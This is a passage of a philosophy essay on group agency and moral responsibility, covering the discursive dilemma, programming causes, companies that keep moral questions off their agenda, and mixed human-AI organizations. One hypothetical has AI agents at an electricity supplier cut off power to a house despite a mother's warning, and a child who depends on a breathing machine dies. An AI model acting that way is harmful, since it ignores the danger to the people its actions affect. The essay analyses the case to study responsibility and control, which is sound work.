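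The dilemma does carry over in one respect. It shows that a procedure can produce an outcome that the people involved oppose, even when they are all sincere and careful and the procedure works as intended. The ferry can sail against the advice of all three inspectors even if no wire has burned out.

### Do the votes show that a group has a mind?

Pettit goes further and argues that a group which keeps its own judgments consistent, even when this means overruling its members, is a subject with its own beliefs and intentions. List and Pettit later defend a similar view, which Moen calls group-agent realism. On this view, we cannot properly explain what such groups do by looking only at their individual members.

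Moen objects that members often do not vote sincerely. Suppose worker A does not want to give up pay for a guard she thinks is useless, and knows that the company will use the premise-based procedure. She believes the danger is serious, but she can vote that it isn't. That premise then fails by two to one, and the pay sacrifice fails with it. Her insincere vote has removed the conflict between the company and its workers.

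Moen considers a university committee deciding whether to give a lecturer tenure, a permanent post. The candidate must be good at both research and teaching. One member thinks she is good at both, and the other two each think she is good at only one. If those two care most about the final decision, they can vote strategically to deny her tenure under the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based procedures. If they care most about having the committee adopt their views on her research and teaching, she gets tenure under all three. The members' preferences therefore settle the outcome whichever procedure they use, and Moen infers that we should explain the outcome by looking at the members.

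Strategic voting can also make a group adopt a belief that no member holds. In another of Moen's examples, the members of a political party all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. But most of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against that premise to keep the party from having to support cuts. The party's denial of something so obvious would be baffling if we treated the party as an agent that forms beliefs from evidence, but it makes sense once we know why the members voted as they did.

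List and Pettit have two replies. A group could choose a procedure that suits its members' aims, for example by voting on premises when the members care mainly about premises. Moen answers that the members' preferences would still determine the result. Alternatively, a group could create a culture in which people approve of sincere votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen accepts that the procedure would then matter as List and Pettit suppose, but doubts that such a culture would last. Members would have to know what everyone sincerely thought and disapprove of lies that got most of them what they wanted.

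Moen's objection is strong against the claim that groups *generally* can't be explained through their individual members, but weaker against the possibility of such groups, since some people vote honestly and others don't know enough about their colleagues' votes to manipulate the result. It also doesn't undermine the two kinds of divergence, because neither requires a group mind. The interlock has no preferences to act on, and nobody at the cable car was pretending. Where people supply the findings, though, strategic reporting is a practical danger. An inspector who is worried about the engine, and knows that her colleagues are not, might report a crack in the hull that she has not seen, hoping that one of them will report one too. If inspectors did this often, the software would get less information about the hull from their reports, and the ferry would become less responsive to real cracks.

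In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) grants that members may vote sincerely but denies that the dilemma alone establishes group minds. Pettit also needs a reason to think the idea of a group that reasons is indispensable. The idea might be indispensable to the best explanation of social life, but social science has rival explanations that refer only to individuals. Or it might be indispensable in practice, because people who pursue a goal together have to keep the group's judgments consistent.

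Roth argues that the trouble with the practical version is identifying who finds it indispensable. If the group does, the argument assumes the group mind it was meant to prove. If an individual member does, she must be rational, but the dilemma makes her look irrational. Roth imagines three colleagues deciding whether to take a train from the airport. They vote on whether it is safe, quick and scenic enough, with the same pattern of votes as the workers, and so they all board a train that each thinks they should not take. We could explain this by supposing that each intends to accept the outcome of the procedure. But then individual intentions explain why they are on the train, and the gap between the group and its members largely disappears.

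Roth considers a reply from Deborah Tollefsen, who defends group minds and holds that members can see that their group has goals and that the group must be fairly consistent to achieve them. This gives each member a reason to accept a result she disagrees with, but only because the group has that reason first. Roth answers that this does not explain why a member should care about the group's goals. If she cares about them personally, we are again explaining the group through its members.

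Pettit could reply that he never denied that the members' attitudes fix the group's. He says that we would have to copy certain facts in order to copy the group, and these include the three travellers' willingness to follow the procedure. The group has still decided that the train is a good choice, though none of the three thinks so. This reply seems right, but the gap it describes is a difference between two verdicts, and Roth doubts that such a difference amounts to a separate mind. Roth suggests a repair to Pettit's view, in which members act directly on the group's decision and treat the matter as settled, just as a person normally treats her own earlier decision to go shopping after work. But Roth remains unconvinced that groups have minds.

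The ferry case supports Roth's caution. The ferry sails even though every inspector judges that it should not, and no inspector has to act against her own judgment, because the software starts the engine. The gap between the members' judgments and the outcome is at least as wide as in Pettit's company, yet few people would say that the three inspectors and the ferry together have a mind. Pettit need not say so either, because on his account a group with a mind must have a shared purpose and make its judgments consistent with one another over time. To count as a person, the group must also be open to criticism when it fails to do so.

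## How a group can control what its members do

Suppose Pettit is right that some groups form judgments of their own. To be to blame for an act, a group must also control the act, and a group has no hands. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit asks what makes any agent, whether a person or a group, fit to bear responsibility for a choice. He gives three conditions:

- **Value relevance.** The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
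- **Value judgment.** The agent has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge which option is better.
- **Value sensitivity.** The agent has the control it needs to choose on the basis of such judgments.

Suppose a company that supplies a town with water must decide whether to close a well that may be contaminated. The choice is value-relevant because people could fall ill. The company can make a value judgment if its staff can test the water, someone can put the proposition "we ought to close this well" to the board, and the board has a procedure for accepting or rejecting it. List and Pettit see no reason in principle why a group could not make moral judgments, since its members make them all the time in their own lives. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, adds that the person who sees the moral point need not sit on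 the board. A junior employee can raise it if she has some way of passing it up the chain of command.

Value sensitivity is the counterpart of reasons-responsiveness, but it is more demanding than the behavioural test for systems, because the agent must be able to act on a *judgment* about value, and an interlock makes no such judgment. Value sensitivity is also a capacity that an agent can have and fail to use. Pettit explains in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do* that when we hold someone responsible for failing to do what her values require, we assume that she could have done it and that the failure is due to her. If the water company judged that it ought to close the well and then left it open, that alone would not show that it lacked control.

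### An argument that only individuals have control

Pettit sets out an argument that no group can meet the condition of value sensitivity:

1. Individual people do whatever a group does.
2. People control what they do, including what they do for a group.
3. One action cannot be under the control both of a group and of the individuals who perform it.
4. Therefore a group does not control what it does.

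If this is right, "the company closed the well" is only a loose way of talking about Ana, the technician who turned the wheel. Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument about the mind. If physical events in the brain fully cause an arm to move, then a decision distinct from those events does not help cause the movement.

Pettit accepts that individuals carry out what a group does and control their own actions, but he denies that this prevents the group from controlling those actions too. He compares this to a closed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule starts the crack by hitting the glass hard enough in the right place. The boiling also causes the crack, by making it almost certain that some molecule would do this even if that one missed. In a model that Pettit developed with Frank Jackson, the molecule is the implementing cause and the boiling is the programming cause.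 The two do not compete, because the boiling cracks the flask by ensuring that there is an implementing cause.

An organization can do the same with people. The water company's board decides to close the well and gives the job to Ana. It names Ben as her backup and tells the plant manager to go herself if neither has reported by six o'clock. Suppose each of the three, when the job falls to them, closes the well nine times in ten, independently of the others. The probability that the well is closed is then 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, compared with 0.9 if the company relied on Ana alone. The board's decision is the programming cause of the closing, and Ana's turning the wheel is the implementing cause. She is what Pettit calls an enactor, a member who carries out a group's decision, or who could have blocked it and did not. She keeps some responsibility because she acts on purpose and could have refused,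 but if she had refused, someone else would almost certainly have closed the well.

List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, still thinks this reply works if one accepts the programming model, but now prefers to argue from a different account of causation. On this account, a group controls an action if its intention makes the difference to whether the action happens. This means that the action would not have happened without the intention, other things being equal, and would still have happened with the intention if the circumstances had been slightly different.

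Suppose the company has seven directors, who vote five to two to close the well. The company's intention passes both tests. The exact pattern of votes fails the first test, because the company would still have closed the well if one of the five had voted the other way. In total, 64 patterns of votes would have led to the same decision.

A critic could answer that "at least four directors voted to close it" is also a fact about individuals and passes both tests. This seems right for a simple majority vote. When the board votes on premises, the corresponding fact is more complicated because it concerns the directors' views on other questions, but it is still a fact about individuals. Pettit can accept this, because he holds that the members' attitudes and dispositions together determine the group's. He needs the company's decision to be a real cause, and it can be one even if it consists entirely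 of what people think and do.

The flask example raises a different worry, that too many things count as programming causes. The boiling water is a programming cause of the glass breaking, but nobody blames the water. Pettit's account therefore also needs his other conditions. The programming cause has to be the judgment of an agent that can tell better options from worse ones.

The judgment also has to be the group's. If the water company's owner made every decision and the staff obeyed, the programming cause would be one person's will. *Responsibility Incorporated* would then give us no reason to look beyond the owner. *Five elements of group agency* discusses a similar case from Thomas Hobbes, in which a single spokesperson decides what the group wants and believes. It concedes that we might describe the result as an individual with many helpers.

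### When a motor turns the wheel

Suppose the company replaces Ana with a motor that closes the well when a clerk enters the board's decision into a control system. Then it is no longer clear that individuals do whatever the company does. People made the decision, typed it in and installed the motor, but nobody turned the wheel. People still control what they do, but the motor is not a person and has no intentions, so it does not compete with the company for control of closing the well.

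If someone revived the argument by pointing to the clerk, Pettit's reply would apply to her, since a colleague would have typed the command if she had been off sick. The flask example also answers Kim's kind of objection, that the electric current alone caused the outcome. The implementing cause in that example was a molecule, which, like a motor, has no intentions.

The claim that the company controls the well is therefore easier to defend with the motor than with Ana. But suppose firefighters are pumping water from the well to save a nursing home. Ana would see them, leave the well open and phone the office, whereas the motor would close it. Her power to refuse made the company's decision a little less certain to take effect, but it also let the system respond to a reason the board had not considered.

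A motor can also do what the company wants without being under the company's control. Suppose the manufacturer has set the motor to close the well automatically at a certain level of contamination. The board later adopts a stricter limit, but nobody enters it into the motor's settings. When contamination rises past both limits, the motor closes the well. It would have done so whatever the board had decided, so by List's test, the board's new policy did not cause the closing. At most, the company controlled the closing through its earlier choice to buy the motor and leave the factory setting alone.

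The board need not approve every movement of the valve. *Five elements of group agency* allows for control at arm's length, in which whoever speaks for the group lets standard routines run, watches them and intervenes if there is a problem. The water company could control its motor this way, but only if someone is watching and can stop it.

A beehive is a group in which no member has intentional control. The hive pursues goals much as a single animal does, finding food and nesting sites in changing surroundings. Pettit regards the individual bees as agents, but thinks they contribute more or less mechanically, without discretion. The exclusion argument therefore does not apply, since no bee has the kind of control that could compete with the hive's. People, by contrast, go along with a group intentionally, even if they do so reluctantly or have no decent alternative. A worker who would starve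 without the job still knows that she is helping the company do what it does. Pettit therefore has to defend the claim that she and the company both intentionally control the same action. If a motor replaced her, only the company would have intentional control.

Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, gives a larger role to what members do unknowingly. Hess holds that a corporation can have beliefs and desires that arise from masses of people doing their jobs, even if none of those people is in a position to see them. By Pettit's conditions, the hospital that unknowingly protected its kidney patients was not fit for praise, though it might seem to be an example of what Hess describes. Its nurses intentionally followed the ward rule, but nobody had put a proposition about the danger to anyone with the authority to accept it for the hospital, so the hospital had no judgment about the danger to act on.

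### Checking new judgments against old ones

Tracking does not identify who is in control, which is partly why Veluwenkamp turned to tracing. On Pettit's account, the one in control could also be the group whose judgment was the programming cause of the behaviour. The account also explains how such a group can correct its own judgments.

Suppose the water company has a board of three that contradicts itself over several months, as Pettit's political party did. In January it finds that the old well exceeds the safety limit, in February it decides to close every well that exceeds the limit, and in March it decides to keep the old well open. Ana cannot act on all three votes. Each vote was two to one, and the director who lost in January still thinks the well is clean.

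No method that settles each question separately by counting votes can rule out such a conflict, so somebody has to compare the results. *Five elements of group agency* describes a straw-vote procedure in which the board would treat the March vote as provisional until the directors, or a committee, had checked it against the earlier votes. When the directors learned of the conflict, they would discuss which of the three positions to give up. If nobody were willing to give way, the board would have failed to form a single agent and might have to dissolve.

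This is why Pettit thinks that a group needs feedback on its own commitments. The directors cannot learn what the company believes from their own opinions. The director who thinks the well is clean has to know that the company now believes the opposite, and reason from that when she acts for it.

A premise-based rule would prevent the contradiction without any feedback, by deriving the closure of the well from the January and February votes. But the rule would close the well even if that left half the town without water. It cannot check whether the safety limit is right, just as a thermostat can track the temperature perfectly but cannot check whether its setting is right. Directors who can see all three positions together can take the bad result as evidence that the safety limit is too strict, and reconsider it.

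Feedback also matters to people outside the group. If the company merely *reports* that it intends to test the water every week and then does not, it can excuse itself by saying that it was mistaken about its own intentions or that it has since changed its mind. On Pettit's account, an agent that *avows* an intention gives up the first excuse, and one that *pledges* to act gives up both. A company can make a pledge through its press office, but it will have trouble keeping it if the people who set next year's budget don't know about it. Pettit's general argument in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* rests on the claims that corporations are "conversable" agents, roughly ones that others can reason with, and that conversable agents are fit to bear responsibility for what they do.

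### A firm that keeps moral questions off its agenda

Suppose the water company adopts a rule that its board may discuss only costs, volumes and legal penalties. The directors are decent people, but the chair rejects any motion that depends on whether something is wrong. In Pettit's terms, the company has the remote ability to make moral judgments, since its members can make them and it could repeal the rule. It lacks the proximate ability, because no moral proposition can come to a vote while the rule stands. Similarly, an adult who has never learned to swim has only a remote ability to swim, and we do not blame her for failing to swim out to a drowning child. If responsibility requires the proximate ability, the company seems able to escape blame by restricting what its board may discuss.

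List and Pettit do not find this disturbing. They expect few groups to adopt such rules, and think society should require groups seeking incorporation to have procedures for considering moral questions. De Haan supports this legal requirement but points out that it does not solve the problem, because a firm may profit from adopting such a rule and some societies will not have the legal requirement.

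De Haan's own solution depends on the difference between an excuse and an exemption. A person may be excused for what she did on a particular occasion if she lacked an ability at the time. She is exempt, meaning that she is not a morally responsible agent at all, for as long as she lacks the general ability to respond to moral reasons. A complete ban on moral propositions takes away a company's general ability, because no member can get a moral consideration accepted however hard she tries. The company is therefore exempt while the ban is in force. But a company can change its rules far more easily than a person can repair her brain. Once it has lifted the ban, others can hold it responsible for what it did under the ban, because they can trace that conduct to its culpable decision to adopt the ban, much as they trace a drunk driver's conduct to the decision to drink.

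This works well if the directors adopted the ban to avoid awkward questions. But de Haan recognizes that a company can also lose the ability by accident, for instance when it narrows each committee's agenda and leaves no committee where anyone can raise a moral issue. It may then be hard to find an earlier culpable decision. Pettit has another reason for holding such a group responsible: doing so may make it fit for responsibility. Parents treat children this way before the children fully deserve praise or blame. Pettit's argument is a good reason to demand that the company change its rules, but it does not show that the company was to blame for the harm it had already done.

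A company can lose its moral competence even if its board is free to discuss anything. In de Haan's account, this happens if evidence no longer reaches the people who decide, or if the people who make the moral judgments have no authority over what the organization does. An intelligence agency would have the second problem if it set up a privacy unit but gave it no power over surveillance. The railway's fault database creates the first problem, because it closes the signaller's report before head office has to act on it. But one such gap hardly removes the railway's general ability to respond to moral reasons. At most it gives the railway an excuse, and it doesn't do even that if the railway is to blame for how the database works.

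The hardest firms to classify are those with a culture in which nobody raises moral objections, even though objections aren't banned and the channels for raising them work. Frank Hindriks argues that such a firm lacks moral competence, because a moral agent needs moral policies that its members accept and apply. De Haan replies that this confuses having an ability with using it. For example, a law firm is still able to settle a case even if all its lawyers are disposed never to do so.

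The reply is convincing about abilities, but guidance control also depends on how the agent's actual mechanism would respond to different reasons. If the lawyers would refuse to settle however strong the case for it, their firm can settle but is not responsive to the reasons for settling. The same is true of a water company whose staff are free to object to a contaminated well but would keep quiet however many people it poisoned. Such silence must be rare, and a firm that ignores small wrongs may still react to a large one. To find out whether it would, we have to ask what its staff would do if the danger were much worse, as well as what its rules allow.

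## Whether an organization that includes machines can be a responsible agent

A water company can consider a moral objection because someone who works there can raise one. But suppose an electricity supplier gives most of its work to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals without a person directing each step. They read the meters, answer the telephone and cut off customers who have not paid. The supplier still employs some electricians, a lawyer and three directors. One night the supplier cuts off power to a house where a child depends on an electric breathing machine, and the child dies. The mother had explained the danger on the telephone, but the program that answered had instructions to discuss only payment. Any of the human employees would have seen at once that the power had to stay on, but none of them knew about the house.

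### From pursuing goals to judging right and wrong

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and AI systems raise much the same problem. Both can be intentional agents, with states that work like beliefs and goals and the capacity to act on them. List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of chips.

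The parallel is not exact. A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, so it took an impossibility theorem to show that they can still differ on particular questions. A program's goals, however, are not made up of anyone's attitudes. Its makers only influence it causally, as parents influence a child. List points out that we don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do.

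An agent needs more than goals to be fit for blame, since a cat has goals too. List therefore adopts a version of Pettit's three conditions, including moral agency, the capacity to judge what is right or wrong and respond to that judgment. The need to fill a responsibility gap does not make something a responsible agent, just as a hurricane is not to blame for the damage it does merely because no person is. A company can become a moral agent through procedures such as an ethics committee. Engineers could try to make a program into one by giving it moral rules or training it on many examples of good decisions. Fixed rules are easier to check in advance, but nobody can list every case. For example, the supplier's programmers could forbid disconnecting homes with medical equipment only if they thought of that case.

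List and Pettit would place a condition on groups seeking incorporation, and List proposes a similar one for autonomous AI. He argues that regulators should allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives take it over in full. Where engineers cannot build a moral agent, the law could make owners or operators strictly liable for any harm, even if they did nothing wrong. The purpose is to stop people from escaping liability by leaving risky decisions to an algorithm.

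*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, finds this too strict. A diagnostic program that made fewer mistakes than doctors would save lives even if it did not understand morality, and regulators can test such programs and withdraw bad ones. Transferring liability would be unfair because the people held liable are, by assumption, not fully responsible. Company officers agreed to the legal duties of their posts, but nobody has agreed to answer for a program that keeps changing after its sale. The reply suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without holding anyone liable.

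The first complaint counts against requiring moral agency, but List's backup would still allow the diagnostic program. The second is weaker, because having to pay is not the same as deserving blame, and a manufacturer could accept liability and raise its prices to cover the cost. But the reply could reasonably answer that we would then just be applying ordinary corporate liability, and the parallel between groups and AI would add nothing. The insurance scheme would also give manufacturers less reason to prevent accidents, unless premiums rose with the number of accidents.

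### Moral grasp in the wrong place

The electricity supplier can certainly pay compensation, but deciding whether it is also to blame requires an account of groups in which people and AI agents work together. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox starts from the view that present AI agents cannot understand moral matters and so, like dogs, cannot be culpable. A company of people understands moral matters through its members, and it keeps this understanding when AI agents join because the remaining humans can still supply it. But a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires humans in suitable roles.

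The supplier's directors know that it is wrong to endanger a child. But if programs handle every disconnection and no complaint reaches a person, the supplier cannot use this knowledge in deciding whether to disconnect the house. It would then not be culpable for cutting off the power. It might be culpable if the lawyer had to approve each disconnection.

Storrs-Fox leaves open which roles humans must fill. Suppose the lawyer has to approve 600 disconnections in an eight-hour day, which gives her 48 seconds for each. That may be enough if the file lists the breathing machine, but more time would not help if the file showed only the debt. Her role is suitable only if she can learn the relevant reasons and can keep the power on by refusing.

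People can also apply their moral understanding before a particular case arises. The directors could have considered customers with medical equipment when they approved the disconnection policy, just as the designers of Auto GCAS considered a kind of crash before any particular crash occurred. If this counts, many more mixed groups will be culpable. It should count here, since an electricity supplier can foresee that some customers depend on medical devices, but it would not make a group culpable for a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

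A company might try to avoid blame by having programs make decisions instead of people. De Haan's answer to firms that ban moral questions also applies here, because others can trace what the programs do back to the culpable decision to remove the people.

Storrs-Fox argues that the people in a mixed company need not form a group agent of their own that we could blame in the company's place. The left-handed members of a university, for example, are probably not a group agent, because they have no goals as a group and coordinate only as part of the university. If AI agents took over all the right-handed members' jobs, it is hard to see how the left-handed members would become one.

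This is convincing for the supplier's electricians and lawyer, who never decide anything together. It doesn't apply to the three directors, who meet and vote and might well form a group agent. But Storrs-Fox claims only that many mixed groups contain no purely human group agent. Even if the board is a group agent, we would be blaming it for its policy, whereas it was the supplier as a whole that cut off the house.

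Research on such groups is at an early stage. Storrs-Fox returned to the question in a July 2025 talk at Oxford, according to the conference programme, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2025).

### Does it matter who made the agent?

Some philosophers doubt that machines or groups could ever be responsible, whatever their abilities. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and emotions, it might still not be responsible because of how it acquired those capacities.

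Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now works as Ann does and approves of it when she reflects, but according to Mele only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like Beth. It may learn a great deal for itself, but it would do nothing unless its engineers gave it an initial goal, and it cannot get rid of that goal.

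Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the people who form a group are ultimately responsible for what it does, because they control it. They create the group for their own purposes, choose how it will make decisions, and control the actions through which it acts. If the group reaches conclusions they do not share, this is because they wanted a procedure that could do so. Hakli and Mäkelä's later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), also rejects the idea that humans and robots could together form a morally responsible collective.

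The point about actions fails because, on Pettit's programming model, a group and a member can both control the same action. The point about design fails because choosing a procedure is different from choosing its results. When two neighbours appoint an arbitrator to settle a dispute about a fence, they want her to be free to rule against either of them, but that does not give them control over her ruling.

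The historical argument needs a different answer. In *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, Collins and de Haan (2023) also start from Beth and ask what sort of history would excuse an organization. They set aside Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition because it requires an agent to see itself as an appropriate target of other people's moral reactions. A person who refuses to see herself this way damages her relationships, but many companies lose nothing by refusing, and some profit from never taking responsibility. The condition would therefore excuse some of the worst offenders, which is a serious obstacle to applying guidance control to organizations without modifying it.

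In one of Collins and de Haan's cases, an organization has long put its workers' safety first. Through no fault of its own, it comes under an outside administrator, who makes its production committee vote on each measure separately. The committee approves higher output, later maintenance and fewer hours for safety engineers. Any two of these measures would be safe, but all three together are not. Each committee member votes for only two, but every measure wins a majority, and several workers die. Under a slightly adapted version of Mele's principle, the organization is not responsible, because the administrator changed its decision-making process without its consent. Collins and de Haan think it is responsible, because it could have protected its workers and should have known that the measures would endanger them.

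To separate this organization from Beth, they propose that an agent is not responsible for an action if either of two things is true:

- The agent did everything one could reasonably expect it to do to avoid manipulation, but manipulation directly caused the action anyway.
- Manipulation bypassed the agent's deliberation and gave it features that determined the manner in which it performed the action.

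An organization should expect interference because it consists of other agents and works under commercial pressure, whereas nobody expects a philosopher to guard against brainwashing by her dean. This organization could have written worker safety into its constitution. Its committee still had to deliberate about what to do under the new procedure.

The more convincing of these explanations is that we can expect different things of Beth and the committee. It is unclear why Beth has less discretion than the committee, since after the brainwashing she also decides how to pursue her new values, for example by choosing which papers to write. A sceptic could also say that the workers' deaths were a tragedy for which nobody was to blame. Collins and de Haan answer that people regularly hold organizations responsible in such cases, and that philosophers should reject such a settled practice only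 as a last resort. This will not persuade someone who thinks the practice is mistaken.

Collins and de Haan also describe founders who set up a company to make a profit from phones, which it cannot do without sometimes using minerals that fund violence. They hold the company responsible, although it never chose its purpose, because it decides how to pursue that purpose. A robot with a built-in goal can also decide how to pursue it. If a fixed purpose does not excuse the phone company, it is hard to see why it should excuse a robot that has all the other capacities of a moral agent. The reply therefore defends organizations but weakens the historical objection to machines, and anyone who wants to blame companies but not robots has to find another difference between them.

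### Who feels the remorse?

That difference could be the capacity to feel, as Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*. Complex machines can already use evidence to judge what someone should do, so they seem to meet the conditions that List and Pettit set for groups. Yet Collins thinks they are not blameworthy, because one function of blame is to make its target feel remorse, which is impossible if the target feels nothing. A blameworthy agent must therefore be capable of "moral self-awareness", a felt awareness that it has done wrong.

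On this account, a company can have such feelings through its members. Suppose one of the supplier's directors, thinking as the supplier and not as a private person, feels that the supplier did wrong. If this feeling falls within her role, and she has it because of that role and while performing it, Collins counts the remorse as the supplier's. Her hunger before lunch is not the supplier's, because her role does not call for her to be hungry.

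A natural objection is that the only feeling here is the director's. Collins agrees that there is only one feeling, but argues that remorse also includes attitudes, and that because these come from the supplier's point of view, the whole emotion belongs to the supplier. Collins accepts a comparison with speech, where the company makes the statement although only the spokesperson's lips move. This comparison helps less than it might seem to, because making a statement does not have to feel like anything, and the objector disputes that an emotion can belong to something other than the person who feels it.

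List considers a similar worry, that an organization may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. List replies that what matters is whether the organization responds, and that some other mechanism could make it respond. Suppose the supplier replaces its last employees one by one with programs that make the same moral judgments and respond in the same way to criticism. For List, nothing relevant changes. For Collins, the supplier stops being blameworthy when the last person capable of remorse leaves. For Storrs-Fox, it may lose its culpability for disconnections much earlier, when no human has a suitable role in them.

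Collins's condition is quite easy to meet, since one director capable of remorse might be enough in a company otherwise run by programs. But her remorse would come too late to help the child. Storrs-Fox's condition has more to do with control, because it requires that someone's moral understanding could have affected the disconnection itself.

*Collective Agents as Moral Actors* (Hormio 2024) argues that we can blame a company without attributing feelings to it. Moral agents must be able to recognize new moral considerations and feel their force, and in a company only the members can do this. But the company can be a "moral actor", which has its own moral positions and expresses them in its actions, and Hormio holds that a moral actor can be fully responsible.

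Hormio imagines Atlantis, an online retailer whose warehouse workers injure their backs. Each board member may choose two areas for investment, and too few choose health and safety. Atlantis thereby treats the workers' health as unimportant, even if no board member thinks it is, and the workers who protest are right to blame the company. A stone with an insult written on it also displays a moral position. Unlike the stone, Atlantis can respond to argument, because its members can understand a new moral point and change its policy. Hormio concludes that a collective can be a moral actor only if it has members who are moral agents.

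Knudsen (2024), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, likewise observes that people blame groups that lack some of the capacities of a competent moral agent, though this does not show that they are right to. On Hormio's account, the members recognize moral reasons and the organization responds by changing its positions and conduct. This suits sociotechnical systems, in which recognition and reaction often occur in different places, but it makes blame depend on a connection between members and organization that can fail. The mother's warning never reached anyone who could have understood it. Hormio could still blame the supplier, because repeatedly failing to look into a problem can itself express disregard, as when a company never checks what callers tell its programs.

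### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the debate has paid too much attention to blame. They argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so blame cannot be fitting when there is nobody to blame. People who believe in such gaps may have overlooked an excuse, or a culprit further back, such as a negligent engineer. They may also have compared a machine with a human adult, as List does. An agent that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

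The argument works against gaps defined in terms of fitting blame. But someone can think it is bad that nobody is fit for blame after a serious harm without claiming there is a reason to blame somebody. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that something may be wrong in these situations, and they think the problem lies in control. In their definition, an agent has a *control gap* when its control over what it causes falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. How much risk is acceptable depends on the kind of agent, and we may demand more of machines than of people.

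We can apply this idea to companies and machines without first deciding whether they are moral agents. The railway, for example, controls the barrier at the level crossing but does not respond to the danger. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe the same kind of failure, in which an organization's roles fit together so badly that a member's information never reaches the people or systems that need it. When a member responds to a serious moral reason but the organization does not, this is therefore often a sign of a control gap. The reactor's interlock, by contrast, imitates moral control over one danger, although nobody in the three rooms recognizes that danger.

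Moral agents have a duty to close their own control gaps. For machines and organizations, the duty also falls on "enablers", such as designers, managers and regulators, who make it possible for the agent to operate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to fulfil it, which would look like this for the electricity supplier:

| Method | What the supplier or the state could do |
|---|---|
| Secure moral agency | Create a procedure through which the supplier considers moral objections and acts on them |
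| Provide meaningful human control | Send calls about illness to an employee who understands the programs and can stop a disconnection |
| Add safety barriers | Make it technically impossible to disconnect registered medical addresses |
| Use social control | Require official permission for every disconnection |

The first two methods increase the supplier's moral control or its ability to imitate such control. The others reduce the risk, so the supplier needs less control. List's legal representatives do neither. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out, appointing someone to answer for a system does not give anyone more control over it. The supplier's representative could accept full responsibility for every death, and the programs could still go on cutting off houses.

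Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are less convincing when they say that a control gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by its enablers. Engineers and managers may take every reasonable precaution and still build a system that responds badly to a danger nobody could have foreseen. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks insist that a bad outcome need not be anyone's fault, and the same should be true of a control gap.

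## Whether a group's responsibility excuses its members

Pettit argues that when an electricity supplier is to blame for a death, its blame does not excuse the people who work there. Suppose a water company decides to reopen a well that it knows to be contaminated. It gives the job to Ana, with Ben as her backup, and she opens the well. She could say that the decision was the company's and that Ben would have opened the well if she had refused. Both claims are true, but they don't excuse her, because the company is responsible for ensuring that someone would open the well, while she is responsible for being the one who did it.

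Guidance control supports this verdict. Like the driver of Fischer's second car, Ana acted on her own reasoning, and that reasoning would have led her to stop if she had seen a strong enough reason, such as children drinking from the pipe. Ben, like the defect in the steering, played no part in what happened.

Pettit distinguishes three roles in which people can be responsible for what their group does. Designers set up its rules or change them. Ordinary members keep the group going by accepting those rules and their results. Enactors carry out its decisions, and include "negative" enactors, such as a foreman who left the well open despite being able to lock it. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) also includes people who authorize what a group does, such as directors, owners and even regulators, if they do so knowingly and voluntarily.

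These roles change when a machine carries out the decision. Suppose a port has a crane that lowers containers automatically. A camera program stops the crane if it detects someone underneath. If the program cannot determine whether someone is there, it sounds an alarm, and an operator in the control room can press a stop button. The port's safety committee votes five to two to run the crane faster, which leaves the operator two seconds to react. The program later fails to determine whether a docker in a shiny raincoat is a person, and it sounds the alarm. The operator presses the button too late, and the container kills the docker.

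No person lowered the container, so the last movement had no enactor in the ordinary sense. The operator was at most a negative enactor, someone who could only have stopped it. Automation puts many workers in this position, since people who used to carry out decisions now watch a machine and can only interrupt it. Whether they are to blame for what the machine does then depends almost entirely on whether they could have stopped it.

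### What each of them could have refused

Whether the operator could have stopped the crane depends on more than whether her button worked. For De Haan, someone has an ability only if they succeed in a sufficient share of the cases in which they try, so one lucky bullseye does not show that a person can hit the bullseye. Suppose the operator stops the crane in time in nine out of ten drills when she is rested and expects an alarm, but in only one out of ten attempts after three uneventful hours. She then has the ability in general but hardly has it at the end of a dull shift. We reach the same answer using guidance control, because that means assessing the mechanism that was actually at work, in this case a tired person watching a screen.

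She may still be to blame for something earlier. If she was watching a film, she could have chosen not to. If she had known for months that two seconds was too little time, she could have reported it or refused to take the shift, and she would be responsible for keeping quiet about the danger.

An engineer on the committee thought the higher speed was dangerous but voted for it because her objection would have lost anyway. Had she voted against it, the proposal would still have passed by four to three. But the same is true of each of the other four who voted for it, so a rule that blamed only people whose votes made the difference would excuse all five. List suggests asking instead whether a vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for the result. Any four votes in favour were enough, and the engineer's was a necessary part of four of the five possible sets of four.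 She could therefore have refused to contribute to the decision, even though she could not have prevented it.

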